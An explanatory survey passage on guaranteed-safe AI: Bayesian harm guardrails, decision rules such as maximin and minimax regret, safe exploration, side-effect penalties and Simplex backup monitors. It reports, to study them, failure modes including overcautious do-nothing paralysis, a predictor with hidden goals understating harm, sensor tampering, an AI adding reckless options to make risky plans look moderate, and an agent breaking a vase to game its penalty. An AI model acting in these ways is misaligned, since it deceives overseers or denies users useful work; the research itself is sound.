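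*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on the GreaterWrong site, argues that checking this requirement amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is missing, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to it. But "closest" here means best at predicting the data, and a theory can predict the data well while being wrong about a rare disaster. The draft is therefore right that no approximate version of the harm bound holds when the truth is missing.

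Keeping several theories can also help protect against sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. No data can distinguish the two while the sensors work, so a small enough α keeps both in the set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### The exploding bandit

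Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. In each episode, every arm has a random list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see, and the machine has a secret list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its list and the secret list both have a one. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible secret lists counts as a theory, and the agent starts with equal belief in all of them. It chooses arms at random but favours those it expects to give higher rewards.

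The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion about half the time, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

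The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied C, the highest harm probability that a guardrail accepts. One guardrail had an unfair advantage because it used the true theory. The table summarises the results.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Near zero for small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
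| Cautious theory | Few | Low |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower at C = 0.1 as early explosions cut episodes short |

With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, even for larger values of C. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as restrictive. The researchers measured explosions and reward but did not count the safe actions refused, so the downside of caution appears only as lost reward.

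Knowing the true theory didn't prevent explosions at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each step. If every action had a 10 per cent chance of harm, 93 per cent of 25-step episodes would end in an explosion. To keep the risk for a whole episode to 1 per cent, C would have to be about 0.0004.

The theorem's guarantee also requires a guardrail that rejects almost everything here, because each secret list has a prior of 1/1,024 and 90 per cent confidence therefore requires α to be below 0.0001. In a separate test without explosions, with larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But it usually underestimated harm for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, so a developer who tuned α by its average accuracy would choose a guardrail that fails on the more dangerous ones.

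### LawZero's later design

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since developed a design that relies less on the most pessimistic theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A guardrail uses the network to estimate how much releasing an output, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a specified harm, and blocks the output if the increase is too large.

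This probability is an average over theories. In the battery example, it would be about 0.012 with the weaker evidence, well below the 0.05 limit that the cautious theory's estimate exceeds. Averaging therefore permits more actions, but it removes the protection for cases where a minority theory is correct. If C is true, averaging allows a discharge that will probably cut the supply. The paper defines safety relative to what the data support, and its definition excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data.

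Its main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals that deliberately understates harm. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors, at initialisation, among those with similar training error, times the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The authors argue that both numbers are small, partly because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

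They illustrate the first number with a mental-health chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the predictor misjudged 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a predictor that always mistakes one kind of flattery for kindness could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

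LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Safety can still trade off against usefulness. If the data leave a 6 per cent chance of disaster, an accurate predictor reports 6 per cent, and a guardrail with a 5 per cent limit blocks the action. Improving the predictor would not change this without more data.

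### A million models

In the discussion where he raised the safe-code objection, Ryan Greenblatt also asked how a system that was conservative over a million models would ever do anything. Joar Skalse replied that models can disagree about almost everything and still agree on the facts that matter. If someone picks a random building on Earth, any particular floor plan may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, an investor can be confident that the stock market will grow on average without being able to predict its path.

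Skalse's reply works for a rule that adds up probabilities across models, but not for a strict worst-case rule. A robot that needs an exit under every possible floor plan will never go in if even one of a million plans has no exit.

The cautious-theory rule has a similar weakness, because its verdict depends on how finely the engineers describe the harmless possibilities. In the battery example with the stronger evidence, the engineers could divide theory A into 900 detailed variants and B into 99, so that, with C, there are 1,000 theories with a posterior of 0.001 each. The variants might differ only in the age of the line's insulators. C now has by far the largest product, so the guardrail refuses a discharge that it approved before, even though nobody's beliefs about the danger have changed and the average probability of harm is still about 0.004.

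If the variants predict different observations, more data would eventually single one out. Until then, a richer list of theories makes the guardrail more restrictive. A longer list also makes the α rule more restrictive, because it usually means a smaller prior for the true theory, which requires a smaller α. With a million equally likely theories and 99 per cent confidence, α must be below one in 100 million, so a theory with a posterior of two in 100 million can block an action.

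Greenblatt doubted that Bayesian methods would do much better than an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. If most networks that fit the data have learned the same misleading pattern, most of the posterior probability will also be on networks with that pattern. Skalse agreed that the two approaches should behave very similarly in the limit if they have the same prior, though a Bayesian method might be more efficient or easier to prove things about. The weights are therefore only as good as the prior. If the prior gives a real hazard a probability of one in a billion, the hazard can have almost no effect on the guardrail's decisions until a lot of evidence arrives, and for some hazards there is no clear evidence before an accident happens.

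### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism combines weighted hypotheses with worst-case evaluation. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, explained it on the podcast AXRP. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world precisely and leave others completely open, whereas an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single distribution that makes predictions about everything. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight and judges an action under each one by the action's worst expected result across the distributions in that set.

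Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. Suppose an agent that holds this hypothesis can bet on each bit, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It bets on every even bit because it is sure to win. For an odd bit, the worst-case expected result of either guess is −1, so it does better not to bet. The agent therefore abstains only on the bits that its hypothesis leaves unrestricted, which is roughly what Skalse's reply requires.

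This also relaxes the assumption that the true theory is on the list. Kosoy points out that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world more complex than itself or, in particular, a perfect model of itself. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a hypothesis whose set contains the truth. The world models in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, which return a set of distributions for each action, use a similar idea.

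Weighting helps much more with lenient safety limits than with strict ones. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that anything may happen. The worst-case probability of harm under that hypothesis is 1, so it adds 0.01 to the total probability of harm. That is acceptable under a limit of 0.05, but it is 10,000 times the limit for a grid controller that must keep the risk of a blackout below one in a million.

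Learning is also more complicated with a set of distributions than with a single one. Kosoy says that updating each distribution in the set separately makes the agent inconsistent over time, so it may abandon a plan after an observation that the plan already allowed for. She and Appel introduced more general mathematical objects to fix this.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The guardrails described so far decide whether to block an action but don't help the system learn more. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that can ask a mentor, such as a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across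 those models.

In the battery example with β = 0.995, the agent includes theory C when the evidence is weaker, because A and B have a combined weight of only 0.99. With the stronger evidence, their combined weight is 0.999, so the agent ignores C.

At each step, the agent also considers letting the mentor act. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor from their posteriors and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero. A very pessimistic agent therefore hands over control at first instead of doing nothing, and it learns from the results of the mentor's actions.

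Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that with a high enough β, the agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a given kind that has never happened before, even if the designers didn't know how to specify it. Unless the mentor causes the event first, it probably never happens. For a grid controller, such an event might be a voltage collapse that spreads across a border.

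The mentor thus takes on the risk of trying new things. Cohen and Hutter's results also require the true world model to be in the agent's list, and the ideal agent needs more computation than any real machine could supply. The theorems describe long-run behavior, so a real controller might keep calling its operators for years. If the mentor never discharges the battery, the agent may never learn that discharging is safe.

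### Data that an idle system doesn't collect

Each observation multiplies the ratio of two theories' posteriors by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. If theory A makes each observation twice as likely as theory C does, C's posterior relative to A's halves every time. Four such observations reduce it 16-fold, and 20 reduce it about a millionfold. If each observation is equally likely under both theories, no amount of data changes the ratio.

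A relay that fails only when the battery discharges is an example of this. While the battery is idle, A and C predict the same readings, so a year of records is no better than a day's for telling them apart. Bengio similarly argues in his talk that several theories can fit even infinite data if nobody can intervene to distinguish them.

In the earlier battery example, slack can break the deadlock. With 4 megawatts of slack and an uncertainty of 0.5 units (50 megawatts) about the effect of full discharge, the controller could run the battery at a fifth of its full rate. Suppose the true effect matches the estimate of 0.3 units, so the line gains 6 megawatts, and the meter is accurate to within 1 megawatt. By dividing the measured gain and its error by one fifth, the engineers learn the effect of a full discharge to within 5 megawatts, or 0.05 units. A single trial has cut the uncertainty by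 a factor of ten, and the controller may run the battery at its full rate.

With no slack, the only permitted rate is zero. The meter shows no change, so the uncertainty stays at 0.5 and the controller stays idle forever, even though discharging is safe and useful.

With very little slack, the controller can still move away from doing nothing, but more slowly. If the slack is 0.4 megawatts, it may discharge at a fiftieth of the full rate. The line then gains only 0.6 megawatts, less than the meter's possible error. If the errors are random and independent, averaging 100 trials reduces the typical error tenfold, and the controller can learn as much as it did from the single larger trial. Averaging doesn't help if the meter always reads 1 megawatt too low, but a reading with the battery off would reveal that offset.

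The system doesn't have to gather all the data itself. Human operators may have discharged similar batteries for years, and engineers can test a relay in a workshop. But someone has to take the actions that produce the data. Cohen and Hutter criticize the standard methods for robust Markov decision processes on these grounds. Those methods assume that someone already knows every transition probability approximately, including those in the failure states that the policy is supposed to avoid, so someone must have observed those failures first.

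### Growing a safe set from a known start

Safe-exploration methods gather data without leaving the region that they can show to be safe. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, searches for the best setting of a system, such as the gain of a robot's controller. It begins with a few settings that engineers already know are safe. A statistical model gives a range for the safety margin at each setting, and a constant L limits how fast the margin can change between neighbouring settings. If the margin at a safe setting z is at least l(z), another setting a is also safe when

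l(z) − L × (distance from z to a) ≥ 0.

The method then tests settings within the safe set, choosing uncertain ones that might be the best or allow the set to grow. Each test narrows the range of possible margins nearby, which can add new settings to the set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends the method to several safety constraints for tuning robots, proves that the safe set must grow after a limited number of tests unless growth is impossible. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe set for such a method as the result of repeating the expansion step indefinitely from the starting point.

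Suppose a motor has settings 2 to 6, and the true safety margins are 0.6, 0.5, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.6. Engineers know that setting 2 is safe, and each test reveals the margin exactly. With L = 0.2, every tested margin is large enough to justify trying the next setting, so the search reaches 6. With L = 0.4, it stops at 4, because a margin of 0.35 is too small to guarantee that setting 5 is safe. Settings 5 and 6 are safe, but the search will never try them. A larger L allows more possible shapes for the margin, so it acts like a larger uncertainty set. If L is too small, the method can approve an unsafe setting.

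*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies the approach to mobile networks, warns of the same failure. With a poorly chosen starting set and cautious exploration settings, the algorithm may never explore beyond that set and may only find the best option within it. This is a milder form of the do-nothing solution, since the system keeps working but doesn't improve.

The search can't cross a gap between safe regions, even when L is right. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling vibrations caused by heat and sound, demonstrates this with safe settings between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15. The best setting is 14. SafeOpt starts in the lower region and finds the best setting there, but it can't reach 14 without testing the unsafe settings in between. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots, likewise guarantees only the best option within its safely reachable set, which may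 not be the best overall.

Starting with more safe settings can help. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) presents an algorithm that avoids getting stuck in a separate region, but it needs more of these settings than SafeOpt does, and engineers have to find them by some other means. For linear constraints, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable quantities.

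Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the idea to systems that move between states. Their method adds a new state only if the state is safe and the system can get back from it to states it already knows. For example, a crater floor might be flat enough for a rover to drive on safely but have no way out. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method never expands beyond the states that are safely reachable from the start.

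All these methods work only if similar actions have similar effects. This is reasonable for a motor or a battery, where a slightly higher setting usually carries a slightly higher risk. But in software, changing a single character can turn a sound program into one that deletes a database. If distance means the number of characters changed, L would have to be so large that testing one program would give no information about the next.

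## Judging actions by regret or against doing nothing

A system that follows the **maximin** rule picks the option whose worst case is least bad. If the default is harmless in every world in the uncertainty set and each alternative does harm in at least one, the system picks the default. Even plentiful evidence against the harmful worlds makes no difference until it rules them out completely.

The statistician Leonard Savage called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, because it can make people act as if they knew nothing, no matter how many experiments they have run. He preferred to judge options by **regret**, the difference between an action's result in a given world and the best result possible there. Another approach still judges actions by their worst case, but measures each one against doing nothing.

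### A treatment that no trial can recommend

The economist Charles Manski formalized Savage's complaint for medical treatments in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), showing that a planner who uses maximin keeps the existing treatment regardless of the data. His lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, contain a short proof.

Suppose the existing treatment cures 50 per cent of patients, and a trial gives a new one to 100 people. A decision rule δ(n) sets the share of future patients who will get the new treatment if n people in the trial recover. If the new treatment's true cure rate is β, the average cure rate under the rule is

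0.5 + (β − 0.5) × E[δ(n)],

where E[δ(n)] is the average share over all the ways the trial could turn out. A rule that never adopts the new treatment scores 0.5 in every world. Compare a rule that adopts it only if all 100 people recover. In a world where β is 0.4, that happens by luck with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so the rule scores very slightly below 0.5 there. Maximin therefore rejects it, along with every other rule that could ever adopt the new treatment.

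*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) extends the result to problems where even unlimited data might not reveal the better option. The theorem requires the status quo's worst outcome to be as bad in the worlds where the new policy is no improvement as it is across all worlds. This condition matters for safety because it may not hold when, for example, a power line will fail unless the controller acts. Maximin may then favour acting.

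### Regret in two worlds

The **minimax regret** rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the default yields 0 in both of two worlds, while acting yields +10 in the good world and −1 in the bad one. Maximin picks the default, because its worst outcome is 0 and the worst outcome of acting is −1. But the default has a regret of 10 in the good world, and acting has a regret of 1 in the bad one, so minimax regret picks acting.

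| Payoff from acting | Largest regret of acting | Largest regret of the default | Maximin picks | Regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −1 | 1 | 10 | Default | Acting |
| +10 or −100 | 100 | 10 | Default | Default |
| +10 or −100, with the bad world's regret multiplied by 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Default | Acting |

In the second row, the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, so judging by regret also leads to the default. In the third, the bad world has a weight of 0.05 because the evidence for it is weak. Regret in that world then counts as 5, so acting is again the better choice. At any weight above 0.1, the default would be better.

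Regret treats a missed benefit as seriously as a loss of the same size. In the medical trial, the new treatment would be adopted under minimax regret if 51 of the 100 people recovered, while a conventional one-sided statistical test at the 5 per cent level would require 59. Minimax regret may be sensible when both treatments are known to be tolerable, but it is a weak standard for a controller whose mistakes could black out a city.

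Minimax regret can also make no use of data. Manski cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye about patients who differ in a continuous characteristic, such as exact weight. Without the assumption that similar patients respond similarly, one patient's result gives no information about how another will respond, and the minimax-regret rule does not use the trial data.

### Weighted regret

Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, developed the version of regret that Dalrymple cites in his plan for ARIA. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which is a probability distribution P over possible states s. Each hypothesis has a weight α(P) between 0 and 1, and at least one has a weight of 1. The score of an action a is

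max over P of { α(P) × Σ P(s) × regret(a, s) },

and the rule picks the action with the lowest score. If every weight is 1, this is the worst expected regret over the whole set. If the set has only one hypothesis, the rule is the same as maximising expected value.

After each observation, the agent updates the weights like the posterior probabilities described earlier, but rescales them so that the largest is 1 instead of making them add up to 1. It also conditions each distribution on the observation. If the observations come from a stable source, the weights of the wrong hypotheses fall towards zero, and the rule approaches ordinary expected-value maximisation. This updating would be inappropriate for an intruder who changes tactics after every attack, because the source isn't stable.

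Halpern and Leung illustrate the rule with a robot that falls down stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake or ten, depending on the height of the stairs. The customer will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the box and count the broken ones.

| Choice | Payoff if 1 broke | Payoff if 10 broke | Largest regret |
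|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

Under maximin the robot goes back, while under minimax regret it checks. Then a passer-by says that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake broke and about 0.35 if ten did, so the hypothesis that ten broke now has a weight of about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing falls to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. Hearing that the first 74 were intact would have been enough to make it continue. Under maximin, the robot would still go back if the passer-by had said that 990 were intact, because the last ten could all be broken.

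These weights avoid one weakness of the cautious-theory guardrail, whose result could change when engineers divided a harmless theory into many variants. The weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so each variant that fits the data as well as the original theory gets the same weight.

The drawback is that many separate dangers count no more than one. Suppose acting yields +10 if all is well and −100 under any of ten possible faults, each with a weight of 0.05. The largest weighted regret of acting is still 5, so the rule still favors acting. But if the weights are relative odds, the faults together are half as likely as the good case, and acting loses about 27 on average.

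The ranking also depends on which other options are available. Halpern and Leung add a reckless option to the cupcake problem, with a payoff of 20,000 or −20,000. Before the passer-by speaks, its largest regret is 20,000, so the robot doesn't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of checking to 14,999, while that of continuing stays at 10,000. The robot switches from checking to continuing because of an option it rejects. The economist Herman Chernoff made this objection to minimax regret in 1954. The problem is more serious when an AI system proposes the options, because the system could add a reckless plan to make a merely risky one look moderate.

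### What a hard constraint leaves for regret to rank

Minimax regret compares only the actions that a safety constraint permits, so it cannot restore an action that the constraint has excluded. Suppose a specification forbids any action that loses more than 50 in any world in the uncertainty set. The action that gains 10 in one world and loses 100 in another is then excluded, however little weight the second world has. Only the default of doing nothing remains, so minimax regret selects it.

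Regret can still measure how much benefit could be lost because of the constraint. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015), a later paper by Halpern and Leung, allows the options used to calculate regret to differ from those the agent may choose. If the calculation includes the forbidden action, the default has a regret of 10, which is the potential loss. Fixing the list of comparison options in advance would stop an AI system from influencing the choice by adding reckless ones.

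Developers would have to put the weights or the regret into the specification itself to change which actions are feasible. Dalrymple includes regret calculations among the operations a specification language should support. For example, a specification could limit weighted regret to 5. In the third row of the earlier table, acting would then pass and the default would fail, so the specification would forbid excessive caution. But it would also permit an action that might lose 100. If developers also kept the hard limit of 50, neither option would pass.

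### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

Dalrymple's plan includes a sample specification that limits the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed "if the AI did nothing". The verifier holds everything outside the system's control fixed at one complete way the unknowns might turn out, such as a particular storm and a particular set of equipment faults, and compares what happens to the person with and without the system's action.

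Inaction always passes this test. Harm would count against it only if the same inaction, in the same circumstances, both harmed and did not harm the same person, which is impossible. Its counted harm is therefore zero under every model, so the feasible set can't be empty, however large the uncertainty set. The default action's slack equals the whole permitted risk. In the earlier example of a storm that brings down two major lines, no dispatch could keep the risk of a blackout below one in a million, but the existing schedule would pass under this specification.

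This avoids an empty feasible set by changing what counts as harm. If the controller could prevent a blackout but leaves the schedule alone, none of the resulting injuries count. If the controller injures someone whom the blackout would have injured anyway, that injury doesn't count either. Even a worse injury doesn't count unless the specification distinguishes degrees of harm. If "did nothing" means nobody ever switched the system on, the controller could rescue someone from the blackout and harm them an hour later without breaking the rule.

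The specification also ignores the injuries an action prevents. Suppose a storm would injure 50 people out of 1,000. By rerouting power, the controller could reduce the number to five, but two of those five would otherwise have been safe. Rerouting would spare 47 people, but only the two new injuries count, and the resulting risk of 2 in 1,000 is far above a limit of one in a million. The verifier would therefore reject rerouting and approve doing nothing.

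Uncertainty can still cause paralysis in another way. Suppose a line fails in one hour out of 1,000 whether or not a battery discharges. If the failures happen in the same hours either way, discharging causes no counted harm. If they happen in different hours, inaction would have avoided every failure that occurs during discharge, and the counted risk is one in 1,000. Nobody can observe the same hour both with and without the discharge, so measurements of failure rates can't show which is true. Unless the world model specifies this, a cautious verifier has to assume the worse case and reject the discharge, even though it doesn't make failures more common.

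Comparing the two failure rates directly would avoid this problem, since the difference is zero. But a system could then move harm from one group of people to another as long as the total didn't rise.

### Three meanings of doing nothing

A specification that refers to inaction has to define when the inaction starts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in small simulated worlds. It used a penalty instead of a hard constraint, so at each step the agent loses reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from the baseline.

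| Baseline | What the agent's present situation is compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The situation when the agent began | The agent may prevent changes that have nothing to do with it |
| Inaction | What the situation would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | What the situation would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A simple comparison misses delayed effects |

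In the test of the starting-state baseline, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent had to reach a goal and could do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, an agent with this baseline could reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. In the test of the inaction baseline, the belt carried a vase, and the agent earned a reward for saving it from falling off the end. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

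The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but it needs a way to handle delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase won't have broken by the next step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, with and without its latest action. The penalty is based on the difference, so the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it puts the vase down.

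Each agent received a score from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour, averaged over 20 training runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three ways of measuring change reduced the sushi score to 0. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty reduced the vase score to 0. A badly chosen baseline was therefore worse than no penalty. The stepwise baseline did well in both tests.

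The agent's behavior also depended on the measure of change. One measure was based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, however small. In a test where the agent had to move a box, this measure led it to push the box into a corner from which nobody could recover it. **Relative reachability**, which averages the loss of access across all possible states, gave a larger penalty for the corner, and the agent took a slightly longer route instead.

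These experiments used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen without the agent. On a power grid, that prediction would have its own uncertainty set. The stepwise baseline also fails when stopping is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since the crash would spill the passengers' coffee anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. They suggest using a better default, such as following the road, but say that this is hard to define for every task. It is easier for developers of a single application, who need only one default.

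A hard constraint based on stepwise inaction could also forbid a harmless plan because stopping partway through would cause damage. For example, a robot might open a hole in a roof at two o'clock, intending to seal it by three, with rain expected at five. If it stopped right after opening the hole, rain would get in, so the constraint would forbid opening it. The reward for finishing the job can outweigh a penalty, but it can't override a hard constraint. Engineers could treat opening and sealing the hole as a single action, provided that the robot can reliably finish once it has started.

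### Improving on an existing policy

Many systems already have a policy in operation, such as the dispatch rules that grid operators follow. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the existing one. If R(π, m) is the total reward of policy π in world m, and π₀ is the existing policy, the problem is:

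maximise over π the minimum over m in U of { R(π, m) − R(π₀, m) }.

The existing policy scores 0 in every world, so the best guaranteed improvement is never negative. If no other policy can guarantee an improvement, the method can return the existing one.

The formula compares both policies in the same world. A more common test requires the new policy's worst result to beat the old policy's best result, even if the two results come from different worlds. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the old policy earns −10 in one world and 10 in another, while the new one earns −9 and 11. The new policy is better by 1 in both worlds, but it fails the common test because −9 is less than 10. The old policy would also fail if compared with itself. Uncertainty that affects both options equally should cancel out, as in the earlier regression example, but the common test counts it twice.

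Finding the best guaranteed improvement is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues therefore simplify the problem by assuming the model is exactly right about the existing policy's actions. Operators usually have the most data about those actions, but the guarantee does not hold if the assumption is wrong.

The experiments tested the simplified method on a model of website customers and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The battery's physics were known, but its prices were uncertain, with ten price levels, of which the existing policy used only three. The simplified method gave the best results in most of the battery tests because it kept the existing policy where price data were scarce and changed it elsewhere. In the customer model, it did much better than the alternatives when there was little data. Trusting the estimated model completely could produce a policy much worse than the existing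 one.

Romain Laroche and colleagues developed a simpler method, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017). It counts how often the records contain each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability of taking that action, and SPIBB optimises the probabilities of the other actions.

For example, suppose that at high prices the old policy leaves the battery idle 60 per cent of the time, sells half the charge 30 per cent of the time and sells all of it 10 per cent of the time. The records contain 40 such occasions, on which the old policy made these choices 24, 12 and 4 times. With a threshold of 10, the new policy still sells everything 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise makes whichever of the other two choices looks better. If the records contained only 12 occasions, all three counts would probably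 be below the threshold, and the new policy would copy the old one.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with a high enough threshold, the new policy is very likely to be at least nearly as good as the old one. A variant can also drop rarely tried actions whose estimated results look poor. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a gradual limit that allows larger changes where there is more evidence. In the paper's experiments, this improved both safety and average performance over the original method.

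In this work, "safe" means that the average reward is unlikely to be lower than before, which is a narrower meaning than in guaranteed-safe AI. A policy that earns slightly more on most days but causes a disaster once in ten years could therefore qualify. These methods also have no data on actions that operators never tried under the old policy. SPIBB leaves the probability of such actions at zero.

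### When the best choice is a mixture

Sometimes no single alternative guarantees an improvement, but choosing between two at random does. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, one option improves on the existing policy by 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse, so neither guarantees an improvement alone. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives an average improvement of 0.5 in both worlds. This guarantee covers only the average over many tosses, so any single choice might bring no improvement.

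The 2026 paper by Montiel Olea and colleagues shows that minimax regret often leads to a mixture of options when data can't settle which is better. Suppose a government has an estimate of a policy's effect in a neighbouring country, and the effect at home could differ from it by up to k. If k is more than about 1.25 times the estimate's standard error, the paper's optimal rules sometimes give the policy to only part of the population. In an example based on real data, k is 18.75 and the standard error is 3.9. Under one optimal rule, the share of the population that gets the policy rises steadily from zero at an estimate of −18.75 to 100% at 18.75.

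Such cases have infinitely many optimal rules, which can lead to different decisions. At an estimate of 18.75, the rule just described gives everyone the policy, while another with the same worst-case regret gives it to about 90 per cent of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the first because, within a broad class of optimal rules, it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates.

A grid company could apply such a rule by trying a new controller in some districts and keeping the old one in others. For an action that can't be divided, such as opening a circuit breaker, the company would toss a coin to decide whether to act. If opening the breaker had a 1 per cent chance of causing a blackout in some world and leaving it closed had none, tossing a fair coin would halve the risk to 0.5 per cent. A verifier with a limit of one in a million would reject the coin toss too, because the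 risk would still be 5,000 times the limit.

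## Backup policies and how a system switches to them

The dispatch rules that grid operators already use can serve as a baseline for comparison and can also run the grid whenever the AI controller's next dispatch fails its check. A **backup policy** is a simpler policy with a stronger guarantee, which takes over when the verifier can't approve the main one. With a backup ready, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next action, rather than that the main policy will stay safe for its whole run.

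Dalrymple includes a backup policy in his plan for ARIA. Its guarantees should hold in a wider variety of situations than those of the high-performance policy, though it performs the task less well. Dalrymple and colleagues would also have the system switch to the backup if anything during operation suggests that the world model is wrong. The backup must then bring the system to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, a full rulebook applies in the scenarios that the designers modelled, and a smaller core specification applies everywhere else. The backup has an easier task than the main policy because it has to meet only the core specification, but its world model makes weaker assumptions about the road, so its uncertainty set is larger.

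### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers call this arrangement the **Simplex architecture**. Lui Sha described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied it to neural networks that controlled a real pendulum and a small rover. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition. The backup is a simple controller that typically halts the system or performs a basic safe operation, and a monitor selects which of the two controls the system.

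The set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe is its **recoverable region**, which is a robust invariant set for that one policy. At each check, a typical monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state and the main controller's proposed action.
2. It works out every state the system could be in at the next check.
3. If all those states are in the recoverable region, it lets the action through.
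4. Otherwise, it gives control to the backup.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. It can't wait until the system is about to break the specification, because a moving vehicle takes time to stop.

Nesti and colleagues computed a recoverable region for the pendulum with a standard method that always gives a subset of the true one, so it may leave out some recoverable states but never includes an unrecoverable one. They recommend simple limits on speed and on distance from obstacles for systems such as the rover, where it is hard to write equations that cover every hazard. Their monitor returns control to the network once it determines that this is safe. Switching back and forth frequently can itself make a system unstable, so designers often require the state to be well inside the recoverable region before the network regains control.

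The backup doesn't have to do the main controller's job. A car's backup, for example, needs to be able to stop the car but not to reach its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

### A car that must be able to stop

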